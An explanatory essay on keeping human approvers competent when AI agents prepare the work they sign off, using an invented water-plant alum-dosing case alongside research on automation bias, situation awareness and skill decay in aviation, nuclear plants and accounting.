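# Keeping Human Deciders Competent When AI Prepares the Work They Approve

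## What does a person still decide when AI prepares the rest?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to carry out a task in many steps. It searches for information, runs other software, writes documents and proposes what to do next. An organisation that uses agents must decide which steps they may take alone. Many let AI prepare an action completely but allow only a person to approve or perform it. This rule is called reserved execution here, and the person is the decider. The agent gives the decider the prepared work, which usually consists of a plan, the artifacts the plan needs (documents, code, settings, orders) and a justification.

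*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent of this kind that plans and runs experiments on a laboratory instrument. Before the agent starts a series, a panel in the conversation shows the sample wells it may use, the objective, the number of injections it may spend, and the method, with buttons to approve or deny. Software has already checked the method against the instrument's requirements, so a method that fails the check never reaches the queue. Nothing runs until the person clicks Approve. The whole series then runs without another sign-off, while software compares each submission with the approved plan. Even the objective on the panel is the agent's wording, based on the operator's message.

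Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked a person to approve individual operations while the agent was running. All 21 kept people involved through approvals, rules that users write beforehand, or limits on the files and services the agent can reach. The sample includes coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, and it is a poor guide to how hospitals or waterworks keep people involved.

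The most obvious reason for the rule is that some actions are irreversible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes this in a formula for designers, under which the agent should refer a decision to a person if its chance of success falls below a set threshold, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. The formula doesn't account for how much that person knows or how many requests they have already received that day. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) comes closer to considering the person. It sorts actions by reversibility and potential damage, and lets low-risk ones through automatically because people who face too many requests start to click Approve by reflex.

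Someone also has to judge an agent's actions as they arise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers cannot test every sequence of actions beforehand, because agents are meant to work without step-by-step instructions. Wang and colleagues emphasise intention, because a request such as "fix this bug" leaves much unsaid and only the person who made it knows what they meant. Organisations also want someone to answer for the result, and in some fields the law requires human oversight.

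Some designers treat human approval as a temporary requirement. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026) proposes a staged design for Jordan's leaky water supply. The agent at first only alerts operators, then makes recommendations that they must approve, and finally controls the network autonomously under human oversight. During the approval stage of such a plan, operators keep or lose the knowledge they will later need as supervisors.

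### Which part of the task stays with the person

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The choice matters because, they argued, automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. A simple autopilot and an agent under reserved execution divide the stages in nearly opposite ways.

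| Stage | Simple autopilot | Reserved execution |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Pilot | AI |
| Analysing it | Pilot | AI |
| Choosing an action | Pilot picks heading and altitude | AI picks; the decider accepts or refuses |
| Carrying it out | Autopilot moves the controls | Decider approves or performs |

The contrast is less clear in later aircraft. The Flight Safety Foundation describes airliners in which the flight computer both works out a solution and flies it, while the pilots evaluate the solution and either stop it or let it continue. If a distracted pilot does nothing, the aircraft carries on, whereas an action that needs approval doesn't happen until someone approves it. Requiring approval is therefore safer wherever waiting is harmless. But a person can click Approve without knowing anything, while a pilot who picks an altitude must first know something about the weather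 and the terrain.

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) hold in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* that generative AI automates all four stages at once. They call the fourth stage "action specification", and in that sense their description also fits reserved execution, because an order with every setting filled in already specifies the action and the person only releases it.

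### A dosing change at a water plant

In an invented example, a shift supervisor runs a plant that turns river water into drinking water. The plant adds alum, a coagulant that makes fine particles clump together so that they settle or can be filtered out. Heavy rain has clouded the river overnight. At the start of the shift, an AI agent sends the supervisor a plan to raise the alum dose from 30 to 45 milligrams per litre, a finished change order with the new pump settings, and a page of reasons. It lists the rise in turbidity (cloudiness), similar storms in the plant's records, and enough alkalinity in the water to absorb the larger dose. The supervisor must approve or reject the order, and the pump settings won't change until someone approves it.

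Suppose the agent's page of reasons is coherent but relies on one outdated number, the river water's alkalinity, which is its capacity to neutralise acid. Each milligram of alum uses up about half a milligram of alkalinity, so the new dose of 45 milligrams per litre would use up about 22.5. The agent took the alkalinity from a laboratory entry of 60 milligrams per litre, which would leave a comfortable margin, but that entry dates from before the storm. Rain has since diluted the river, and the true figure is 20. The new dose would therefore exhaust the alkalinity, the water would turn acidic, and the alum would no longer clump the particles properly.

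Apart from the figures and the mistake, most of this is realistic. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants* describes dosing recommendations that can arrive on operators' phones at shift change, for them to accept or decline. The magazine reports that operators at a plant in Pima County, Arizona, cut the feed rate of disinfection chemicals by 49% after they adopted a predictive model. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partners tell plant owners to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop. They add that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in such plants.

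Had the supervisor prepared the change by hand, the work would have taught several things along the way:

- What the river is like this morning. Guidance from the State of Oregon has operators ask whether the dose suits the water's pH, alkalinity and turbidity. A fresh alkalinity test would have shown the 20.
- How this particular water responds to alum. Operators find out with a jar test: they stir different doses into a row of samples and watch which one clears best. Schott (2020), in *Jar Testing Made Easy*, reports more than 1,400 such tests at 37 Californian plants, with procedures that accurately predicted results at full scale.
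- Whether earlier storms are a fair comparison. Oregon's guidance warns that past practice alone may not be enough, and it suggests a jar test on a good day too, which gives the operator a picture of healthy water to compare with.
- What the pumps really deliver, as opposed to what the screen shows. Washington State's *Core Standard Operating Procedures (SOPs) for Water Treatment Plants* include calibrating the chemical feed, working out the current dose from the feed pump's drawdown, and protecting against overfeeding.
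- How close the choice was: which doses nearly worked, which failed, and what the first sign of trouble would look like an hour later.

A tired supervisor preparing the change by hand might copy the same outdated alkalinity figure, and the agent can search more storm records than any person would. But a supervisor who runs the jar tests has a second chance to notice the error, because they can see that a sample that should clear stays cloudy, which they wouldn't see by reading the agent's page of reasons.

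### Awareness, bias and missing skill

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. For the supervisor, that means knowing that alkalinity is 20, understanding that this limits the alum dose, and expecting the pH to drop if the order goes through. A person can have the first without the other two, and a screen full of correct readings helps with perception at most. This worry predates AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined factories that automated routine work and left operators to handle abnormal conditions. Researchers call it the out-of-the-loop problem when people who must take over a task from a machine perform it more slowly and less well.

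Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites a standard definition that describes using the machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The supervisor shows this bias by approving 45 because the agent proposed 45, or by skipping the alkalinity test because the agent raised no alarm. Sterz and colleagues note that the bias is more likely when a system is reliable, because it is then rational to spend one's attention elsewhere. A supervisor who has seen two hundred sound orders has good reason to expect another, so it would be wrong to attribute the bias to laziness.

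Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. A supervisor who ran jar tests for ten years and then spent three approving prepared orders may have become slow at the test, or may misjudge what the jars show. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They also list, among the benefits of keeping a human in the loop, that oversight "maintains human training". Oversight can do this only if it includes some of the work, because approving an order exercises almost none of the abilities listed above.

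Newcomers face a different problem, never-acquired skill, which is an ability that a person fails to develop because the machine did the work that would have taught it. Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that people who use agents may never build the foundations of expertise in the tasks they delegate. A refresher course can help an operator who is out of practice at jar tests, but it does much less for one who has never run a jar test and may not know that the agent's alkalinity figure can go out of date. The evidence on newcomers is also thinner. Pak and colleagues observe that the classic findings on automation come exclusively from trained operators in bounded domains, and they consider it an open question whether the same effects persist, intensify or change in untrained users of generative AI.

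### Authority, ability and willingness

People often mean different things by "human in the loop". Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to several traditions. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential acts; and in machine learning, the human supplies feedback for training. An agent's user now has all of these jobs. The phrase also leaves open whether the human could and would stop a bad action, which depends on whether they have the authority to refuse, can recognise when they should, and are willing to do so.

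The division simplifies an account by Sterz and colleagues, who hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if the person has causal power over the system or its effects, "epistemic access" (sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what could be done about it), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Causal power corresponds to authority, epistemic access to ability, and fitting intentions to willingness. Self-control belongs to both ability and willingness, because it covers keeping one's attention on the task and following through on a decision. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

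Authority has to be real. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work. If the plant manager reissues every order that the supervisor rejects, the Reject button is also a pseudo-option. Reserved execution does secure authority when it is properly enforced, because no alum flows at the new rate until a person acts.

However, it does not show the supervisor that the alkalinity figure is old. *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 World Economic Forum commentary, argues more generally that regulation can guarantee that a person may intervene but not that the person can still tell when to. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of their four conditions because it is what makes a person likely to meet them. A supervisor whose working knowledge of alum chemistry has faded still has the authority to intervene but can no longer judge when to use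 it, and the approval record does not show this change.

Someone who has both can still lack willingness. In interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely people watch an agent varies with how risky the task feels, how far they trust the agent, and how much time and energy they have. The volume of approvals also wears people down. A single request to a coding agent can trigger dozens of approval prompts, according to Wang and colleagues, who describe users turning into "OK-button machines". Accountability can also discourage people from intervening. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let a doubtful output pass if they have no good explanation ready. The supervisor who feels vaguely uneasy about the order but has a full page of reasons against that unease is in this position.

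These need to be kept apart because the remedies differ. Chemistry lessons won't help a supervisor whose manager ignores their rejections, nor will a more prominent Reject button help one who cannot see what is wrong. The distinction also matters for blame. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they have causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. An organisation that reserves execution for a person so that somebody will answer for the result defeats that purpose if it lets the person's knowledge decline. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call the outcome an illusion of human control, in which people carry the responsibility without the agency to prevent harm.

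*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) raises the same concern about military agents that interpret data for targeting. It argues that displacing a human simply means making that person's judgement insignificant to the outcome. It considers the reply that human judgement already entered when people developed and tested the agent, but finds that judgement too remote from the particular result. The dosing agent has the same problem, because the engineers who tested it had not seen this storm.

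The water plant could measure the supervisor's significance to the outcome. One measure is the catch rate, the share of faulty prepared work that the supervisor notices and stops or corrects. Another is unassisted performance, or how well the supervisor would set the dose with the agent switched off. Both could be high when the plant installs the agent and low three years later, even if the same person is still approving the doses. What conditions keep someone who only approves prepared work able to recognise an order that should not go through, and what resources does an organisation need to maintain those conditions?

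## Why do people who supervise machines lose track of the situation?

Most of what researchers know about losing track of a situation comes from factories and airlines, where people watched machines long before anyone used an AI agent. In slides from 2000, Mica Endsley, an engineer who specialises in situation awareness, splits the out-of-the-loop problem into two difficulties: noticing that the system has failed, and working out what state it is in. Both are easier for someone who has been running the process by hand.

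### How awareness slips away

Endsley and Kiris (1995) name three causes of this loss of awareness in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*. People process information passively instead of actively, the feedback they get changes, and they monitor less well.

The first cause is that people who only watch an automated plant don't build up the knowledge of its current state that manual operators do, though they may look at the same screens. Operators who control a process by hand keep in mind the results of their own predictions and decisions, such as when a tank will be full or which change has yet to take effect. Bainbridge calls this working storage, and it takes time to build. Manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before they took over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who only watches makes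 fewer predictions, and so has fewer expectations to compare a strange reading against. Bainbridge even wonders whether very good displays make this worse, since people remember information better when they have had to work out what it means.

People who supervise a machine get different feedback because they no longer act themselves. An operator who raises a dose sees how the water responds and learns whether they understood the river correctly. Bainbridge points out that automatic control can also hide a failure by compensating for it until the failure is beyond control. Suppose a water plant's controller adds caustic soda whenever the pH falls. As a storm dilutes the river's alkalinity, the controller adds more and more soda, and the pH line on the screen stays flat until the pump reaches its limit. An operator adding the soda by hand would probably have wondered by the third increase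 why the pH kept falling.

One way monitoring breaks down is through a failure of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare. Bainbridge, citing experiments by Mackworth (1950), says that even a highly motivated person can stay attentive to a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour. Making operators keep a log is a classic remedy, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

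The other is complacency, where the person could watch but attends to other things because the machine has been right for so long. It can happen without tiredness, and competing work encourages it. The evidence for it is inconsistent. Bainbridge quotes an observation from 1972 that people let the computer do most of the work when loads were light but stepped in and overrode it when loads were heavy, which is roughly the reverse of what one would expect. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed, since only some of the studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road.

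Experiments may well understate complacency in people like the water-plant supervisor, who has not yet seen a bad order. Most experiments stage several failures in one session, and people who miss the first tend to do better on the next because they now expect one.

### The ironies

Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves them the rest, an "arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody chose to suit human strengths. Operators are usually left to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

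Taking over requires skill with the controls. Experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, whereas inexperienced operators make the output swing around the target. An operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become inexperienced again. The swings also make the situation harder to follow, because the operator can't tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or a misjudged adjustment. People usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than average, but automation has reduced their skill and the emergency has increased their workload. Even an operator whose skills are intact has very little information to go on if they have to act fast, because they haven't had time to build up working storage, their mental picture of what the process is doing.

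A different flaw in monitoring is that the operator has to check a controller that was installed because it does the job better than the operator. If engineers can fully specify the decisions, a computer will make them faster and take more factors into account than any person can follow. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if the company brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should settle the matter. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". I would limit the argument to cases where checking an answer is about as hard as finding it. Some answers are much easier to check. For example, a jar test shows whether an alum dose clears the water without anyone repeating the agent's search through records of past storms.

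The argument about manual skill also applies to knowledge. Operators can devise a response to an unfamiliar fault only if they understand the process, and Bainbridge holds that they develop this understanding by using their knowledge and getting feedback on whether it worked. They mostly forget theory learned in a classroom without practice. Some operators seem to have felt the loss themselves. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual.

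Her remedies depend on how much time there is. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic. If it develops somewhat more slowly, operators can gain time with responses rehearsed on a simulator until they are second nature. If the process can be left alone for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening. The paper is an argument based on examples and other people's studies, with no experiment of its own. Later researchers tested parts of it.

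### Freezing the task to ask questions

Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. They compared five arrangements. In the first, people worked alone, and in the second, the system advised them. In the third, the system chose an action but needed the person's consent to carry it out, a small-scale version of reserved execution. In the fourth, it acted unless the person vetoed the action, and in the fifth, it acted by itself. Then the expert system failed, and people had to decide without it.

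Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique to measure awareness. The experimenter stops a simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, blanks the displays, and asks what a value is, what it means for the task, and what will happen next. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulation's record. People may not know how aware they are, so the experimenter doesn't ask them to rate their own awareness. But the pause interrupts the work, and blanking the displays makes the method partly a test of memory. Some researchers argue that knowing where to find a fact should also count as awareness.

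People with low awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Full automation lowered awareness, and the arrangements that left people some control preserved more of it. The loss was in the second level of awareness, understanding, so participants could still report the basic facts but grasped less of what they meant. Endsley and Kiris therefore blamed passive processing more than poor monitoring, since people who had stopped looking would have lost the facts as well. The participants were students doing an unfamiliar task for a short time, and the harm was a delay, which matters a great deal in a cockpit but perhaps very little in an office.

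### Eighteen experiments together

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined this study with 17 others that compared different degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if the machine took on a later one of Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages, or did more within a stage. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), compare the pattern to trees, saying "the higher they are, the harder they fall."

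Few of the 18 studies reported the size of their effects, so the team compared rankings instead. Within each study, they ranked the conditions once by degree of automation and once by result, treating results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. The correlation between the two rankings is +1 if they agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
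|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

So more automation tends to help during routine operation and hurt when something goes wrong. The figures measure how consistently the results point one way, not how much worse anyone performed. The average for awareness also hides disagreement between studies, since awareness fell in five, didn't change in four and rose in two. The result for workload narrowly missed statistical significance.

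Six of the studies compared a machine that only gathers or analyses information with one that also selects the action. In these studies, the correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance rose to +0.68, while its correlation with performance after a breakdown dropped to −0.90. The team thinks this is because choosing an action yourself fixes the situation in your mind, much as people remember words they have produced better than words they have read. This finding bears most on prepared work, because an agent that hands over a finished order has also selected the action.

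I'd treat the −0.90 only as a strong hint. The team looked for the boundary after seeing the data. The meta-analysis's results table suggests that only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Onnasch and Manzey's group in Berlin.

Leaving the last step to a person may still have some value. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified a target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. These pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots under full automation. This result supports leaving the final action to a person over giving people no role, but it doesn't show how well a pilot who only releases the weapon understands the target.

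### The nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson, an engineer in Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubt that any of this applies to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Little of the trade-off remains when they present the results of those four experiments separately.

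The complaint is fair, but their table is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the four studies tested experienced air traffic controllers, who did somewhat worse with an unreliable aid than by hand. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the ranking method recorded it as zero. Studies of professionals are usually small, so they often miss real differences that this method then records as zero.

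Their own evidence comes from full-scale simulators of nuclear power plants. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four studies:

- In 2009, automation took a simulated plant from cold start-up to half power while operators helped when systems failed. The researchers searched the performance data for moments when a crew had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable ones. After experts had examined each of them, the decline that the researchers expected was absent.
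- A 1998 study had experts sort six realistic scenarios by level of automation. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the sorting from technical records, almost any classification was possible. "More automation" may be hard to define in a real plant.
- In a 2002 study in France, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. The participants worked individually, without a crew.
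- A second 2002 study compared four degrees of procedure automation. Awareness rose with automation, and workload and performance didn't change.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports the last of these. Licensed crews worked through procedures with a computerised aid, and in each scenario a relief valve stuck open. If the trade-off held for professionals, crews with the most automated aid should have known the least about the plant and handled the valve worst, but neither happened.

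Wickens and colleagues made five objections. The fault was in the plant, not the aid, and a good aid might well help people manage a faulty valve. The study measured awareness by asking operators which plant parameters were important, which a knowledgeable operator could answer without knowing whether a valve was open at the time. Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test for a trade-off between performance in routine operation and performance during a failure. Finally, the operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, which Jamieson and Skraaning discounted because performance hadn't changed.

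Jamieson and Skraaning had already defended the awareness questionnaire in their slides. It had detected differences between scenarios in another experiment, and they noted that similar methods had found expected effects before. They took up the first objection in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which uses three aviation incidents to argue that researchers define automation failure too narrowly. Automation often does exactly what its designers intended with bad sensor input, but to the operator that is still a failure.

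I think Jamieson and Skraaning are right on this last point, and it fits the water plant well, where the agent reasons correctly from an old alkalinity figure. But their experiment still doesn't test that situation, because the crews had a working aid and a faulty valve, while the supervisor has a working valve and a wrong order. I'm also reluctant to dismiss the operators' reports. Experienced people may notice that their margin is shrinking before their performance shows it, although they may also just dislike automation.

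Other research in realistic settings also favours automation. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues found that people doing a complex control task felt their workload was lower as automation increased, both in normal running and during disruptions. Performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. Wickens and colleagues respond to findings like these by pointing to aviation accident reports, which often mention lost awareness. Those reports can't show how common the problem is, because they leave out the flights where automation kept a tired crew out of trouble. Wickens and colleagues themselves say the question is still open for real work settings, which seems right.

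### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau (BEA) published its *Final Report* in 2012. BEA had earlier divided the flight into three phases, which help readers follow what the crew could have known.

The first phase ended when the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit, and two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the measured speeds no longer agreed. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the bureau's finding that this disagreement led to the disconnection and to a change of "law", which switched the flight computers to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The copilots now had to fly by hand, at high altitude and in turbulence,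 without reliable airspeed readings.

In the second phase, before the stall warning, the copilots had to work out what had happened. Neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The pilot flying made large roll inputs and pulled the nose up sharply. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the aircraft left the range in which it could fly safely less than a minute after the disconnection, before the captain returned. BEA blames, among other things, "the failure of the attempts to understand the situation" during that minute.

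In the third phase, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots never mentioned it. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose. According to AVweb, the pilots had no direct display of this angle. The whole descent from 35,000 feet took four and a half minutes (AeroSafety World, 2012).

The sequence fits Endsley's two difficulties closely. The copilots knew at once that something had failed, but never worked out what state the aircraft was in. The stall warning sounded, but they don't seem to have recognized the stall or foreseen the effect of the nose-up input. It is much less certain that hours of supervising an autopilot caused this. Neither copilot had any training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude or with doubtful airspeed readings. The instruments were also misleading, and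 cooperation between the two broke down. Pilots with the same training who had flown by hand all night might have made the same mistakes, and we can't separate these causes using one accident.

### Minutes or hours, and a written file

The shift supervisor at the water plant is much better off than the copilots. The order can wait while the supervisor walks to the laboratory, and Bainbridge ends her paper by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but are less effective under it. The half-hour limit on vigilance hardly applies, because the supervisor doesn't have to keep watch to notice an order that needs a signature. The supervisor also faces nothing like Endsley's blank screens, because the figures stay on the page and anyone who forgets the turbidity can look it up.

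Passive processing does carry over to approving an agent's orders. A person who reads that alkalinity is sufficient can repeat the statement without having worked out how much alum the water can take. Endsley and Kiris found the same pattern, in which people knew the facts but understood the situation less well. More time helps only if the supervisor uses it to work some of this out. Manual operators in the 1980s needed a quarter of an hour or more to get a feel for a process they already knew, so someone who approves an order two minutes into the shift is relying almost entirely on the agent's assessment. Complacency also carries over, probably in a stronger form, because an approver with a queue of orders always has other work competing for attention.

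The laboratory evidence on takeovers fits the water plant case less well. In those studies the machine broke down, so people knew they had to take over by hand. The agent at the water plant hasn't broken down, and the supervisor can't tell from the file that the river needs testing this morning.

Time pressure can also return after the approval. If the supervisor signs the plan and the water turns acidic an hour later, they have to diagnose a process they didn't set up, using a plan they read but didn't write, while cloudy water moves towards the filters.

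## Do skills fade when AI does the preparation, and how fast?

Skills fade slowly enough that nobody may notice. Regaining them also takes longer than catching up on current conditions, which a supervisor who has lost track of the river this morning can do by going to look at it. Aviation researchers have studied which abilities fade first.

### What airline pilots kept

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took away the automation piece by piece. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and steers it from one waypoint to the next. The researchers counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned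 altitude or 10 knots from an assigned speed.

The pilots had kept most of their hand-flying skill. Only two of the 16 ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows which control inputs to make. Yet when the pilots flew an arrival that way, they left the assigned course in only one of 48 assignments. They missed seven of 48 speeds and five of 48 altitudes, compared with four and one on autopilot, and the differences weren't statistically significant. They held speed less well after abandoning a landing, missing 12 of 32 assignments in one of the two hand-flying conditions.

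The researchers then switched off the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacon. All 16 had learned to do this, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they remembered how to work the equipment. Many then lost their place in the procedure. Seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the approach, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three went below the minimum altitude. Four read out an altitude from the chart and then never descended to it. Only one of the 16 made no error of this kind.

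Casner and colleagues also disabled the cockpit's failure warnings without telling the pilots, and introduced three instrument faults. Nearly all of the 16 pilots said aloud that something was wrong, but they were less reliable at working out what. When the heading indicator drifted, 15 noticed a problem, ten compared it with the other instruments and nine diagnosed it. The last fault made every airspeed display wrong, much as on Air France 447. Fifteen pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off between four and 13 times before they resolved the problem. Pilots who had practised puzzling readings in their airline's training did no better, possibly because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

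The study has no earlier scores for these pilots, so it can't show that their skills declined. Navigating without a map display may also just be harder than holding an altitude. But an older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe did measure a decline. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight deteriorated significantly. Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are learned by repetition, like tying shoes, whereas cognitive skills require a person to stop and think.

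The 747 pilots were still flying, but for years a computer had navigated while they were supposed to check it, which is fairly close to the position of someone who approves an agent's plans. The researchers suspected that the checking had lapsed, so about every two minutes they asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots who follow along keep their skills. It could equally mean that distractible people navigate badly, and with 16 pilots it is hard to tell which.

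Not every study agrees with their finding on hand skills. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, concludes that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills. Both results can be true if the loss is real but usually too small to put an aircraft 300 feet off its altitude.

### Planning a flight with a tablet

Flight planning is closer to the supervisor's work than flying is, because the aid supplies figures and a person decides whether to rely on them. Volz (2018) began by interviewing pilots about how they plan. They let a tablet do the exact calculations but estimated each answer themselves so that they would notice an absurd figure. They said novices tend to skip the estimate and trust the output, even when someone has entered the wrong wind speed or used a template with errors in the aircraft's specifications. The pilots thought people should learn to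 do the calculations by hand before using an aid, because doing so teaches them to estimate.

Volz then ran an experiment, also reported in an article with Dorneich, *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*. Fifty-nine students with no flight-planning experience learned to work out headings, flight times and fuel on an E6-B, a hand-held calculator that works like a slide rule. Everyone had to pass a practice test without errors before starting. There were five sessions, two weeks apart, and 46 students completed them all. One group always used the E6-B. Another alternated between the E6-B and a tablet version. The third used the E6-B in the first and last sessions and the tablet in the three between.

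| Group | First session | Last session |
|---|---|---|
| Always by hand | 73% correct | 50% correct |
| Alternating | 75% | 47% |
| Tablet in between | 78% | 37% |

The tablet group's scores fell significantly more than those of the group that always worked by hand. The thesis treats this as full support for its hypothesis, which overstates the result. By the last session the three groups' scores didn't differ significantly, and the students who worked by hand had dropped to 53% by their second session. More than half of the tablet group's decline might therefore have happened without a tablet. Nobody told the students whether their answers were right, so some may have been practising their own mistakes.

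The groups differed more clearly in effort. In the last session, the tablet group took about ten minutes, while the group that always worked by hand took just under seven. The tablet group also rated the workload more than twice as high. An organisation that expects staff to take over when its AI is down should allow for the extra time.

The experiment tested calculation but not estimation, so it does not show whether the rough mental check that the pilots relied on also fades. That check matters more than the arithmetic for someone who reads finished plans.

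### Months without practice

Researchers usually study skill decay by training people, keeping them away from the task for a while and testing them again. Most of this research doesn't involve automation. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reviews more than a century of it. The best-known summary (Arthur et al., 1998) found almost no loss within a day and a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after a year or more, which would move an average performer to roughly the bottom tenth of the original group. But about half of the data came from gaps of a week or less, and only 2% from gaps of more than a year.

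A newer meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 457 reports and includes many longer gaps. It finds that accuracy declines by about 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by about 0.06. People lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. This suggests that someone returning to a neglected task may work at a confident pace while making more mistakes. The comparison is rough because people can trade speed for accuracy and may do so differently after a break.

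These figures apply to skills with a physical component, such as running a jar test. There are no equally good figures for judgements, such as recognising that an alkalinity reading looks too high for a river in flood. According to Tatel, earlier reviewers concluded that people retain know-how better than factual knowledge, which fits what happened to the pilots. The loss can be severe even for skills that people know they may need. In one study Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in them.

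The figures also apply to people who stop using the skill completely. A supervisor who reads dosing orders every day still thinks about alum, and may do some of the work by hand when the agent is down. The 2025 meta-analysis lists occasional chances to use a skill among the factors that may change how fast it fades. How much practice is enough depends on the task and on what the organisation can afford.

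### The accountants

The best-documented case from an office involves ordinary software rather than AI. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied an IT services firm whose managers discontinued a program for fixed-asset accounting, the record of what a company owns and what it is still worth. According to Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), the accountants had used the program continuously for more than a decade. When it was gone, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. iTnews' *AI and skillsets* reports that they couldn't complete the work without the program, which caused major problems for clients.

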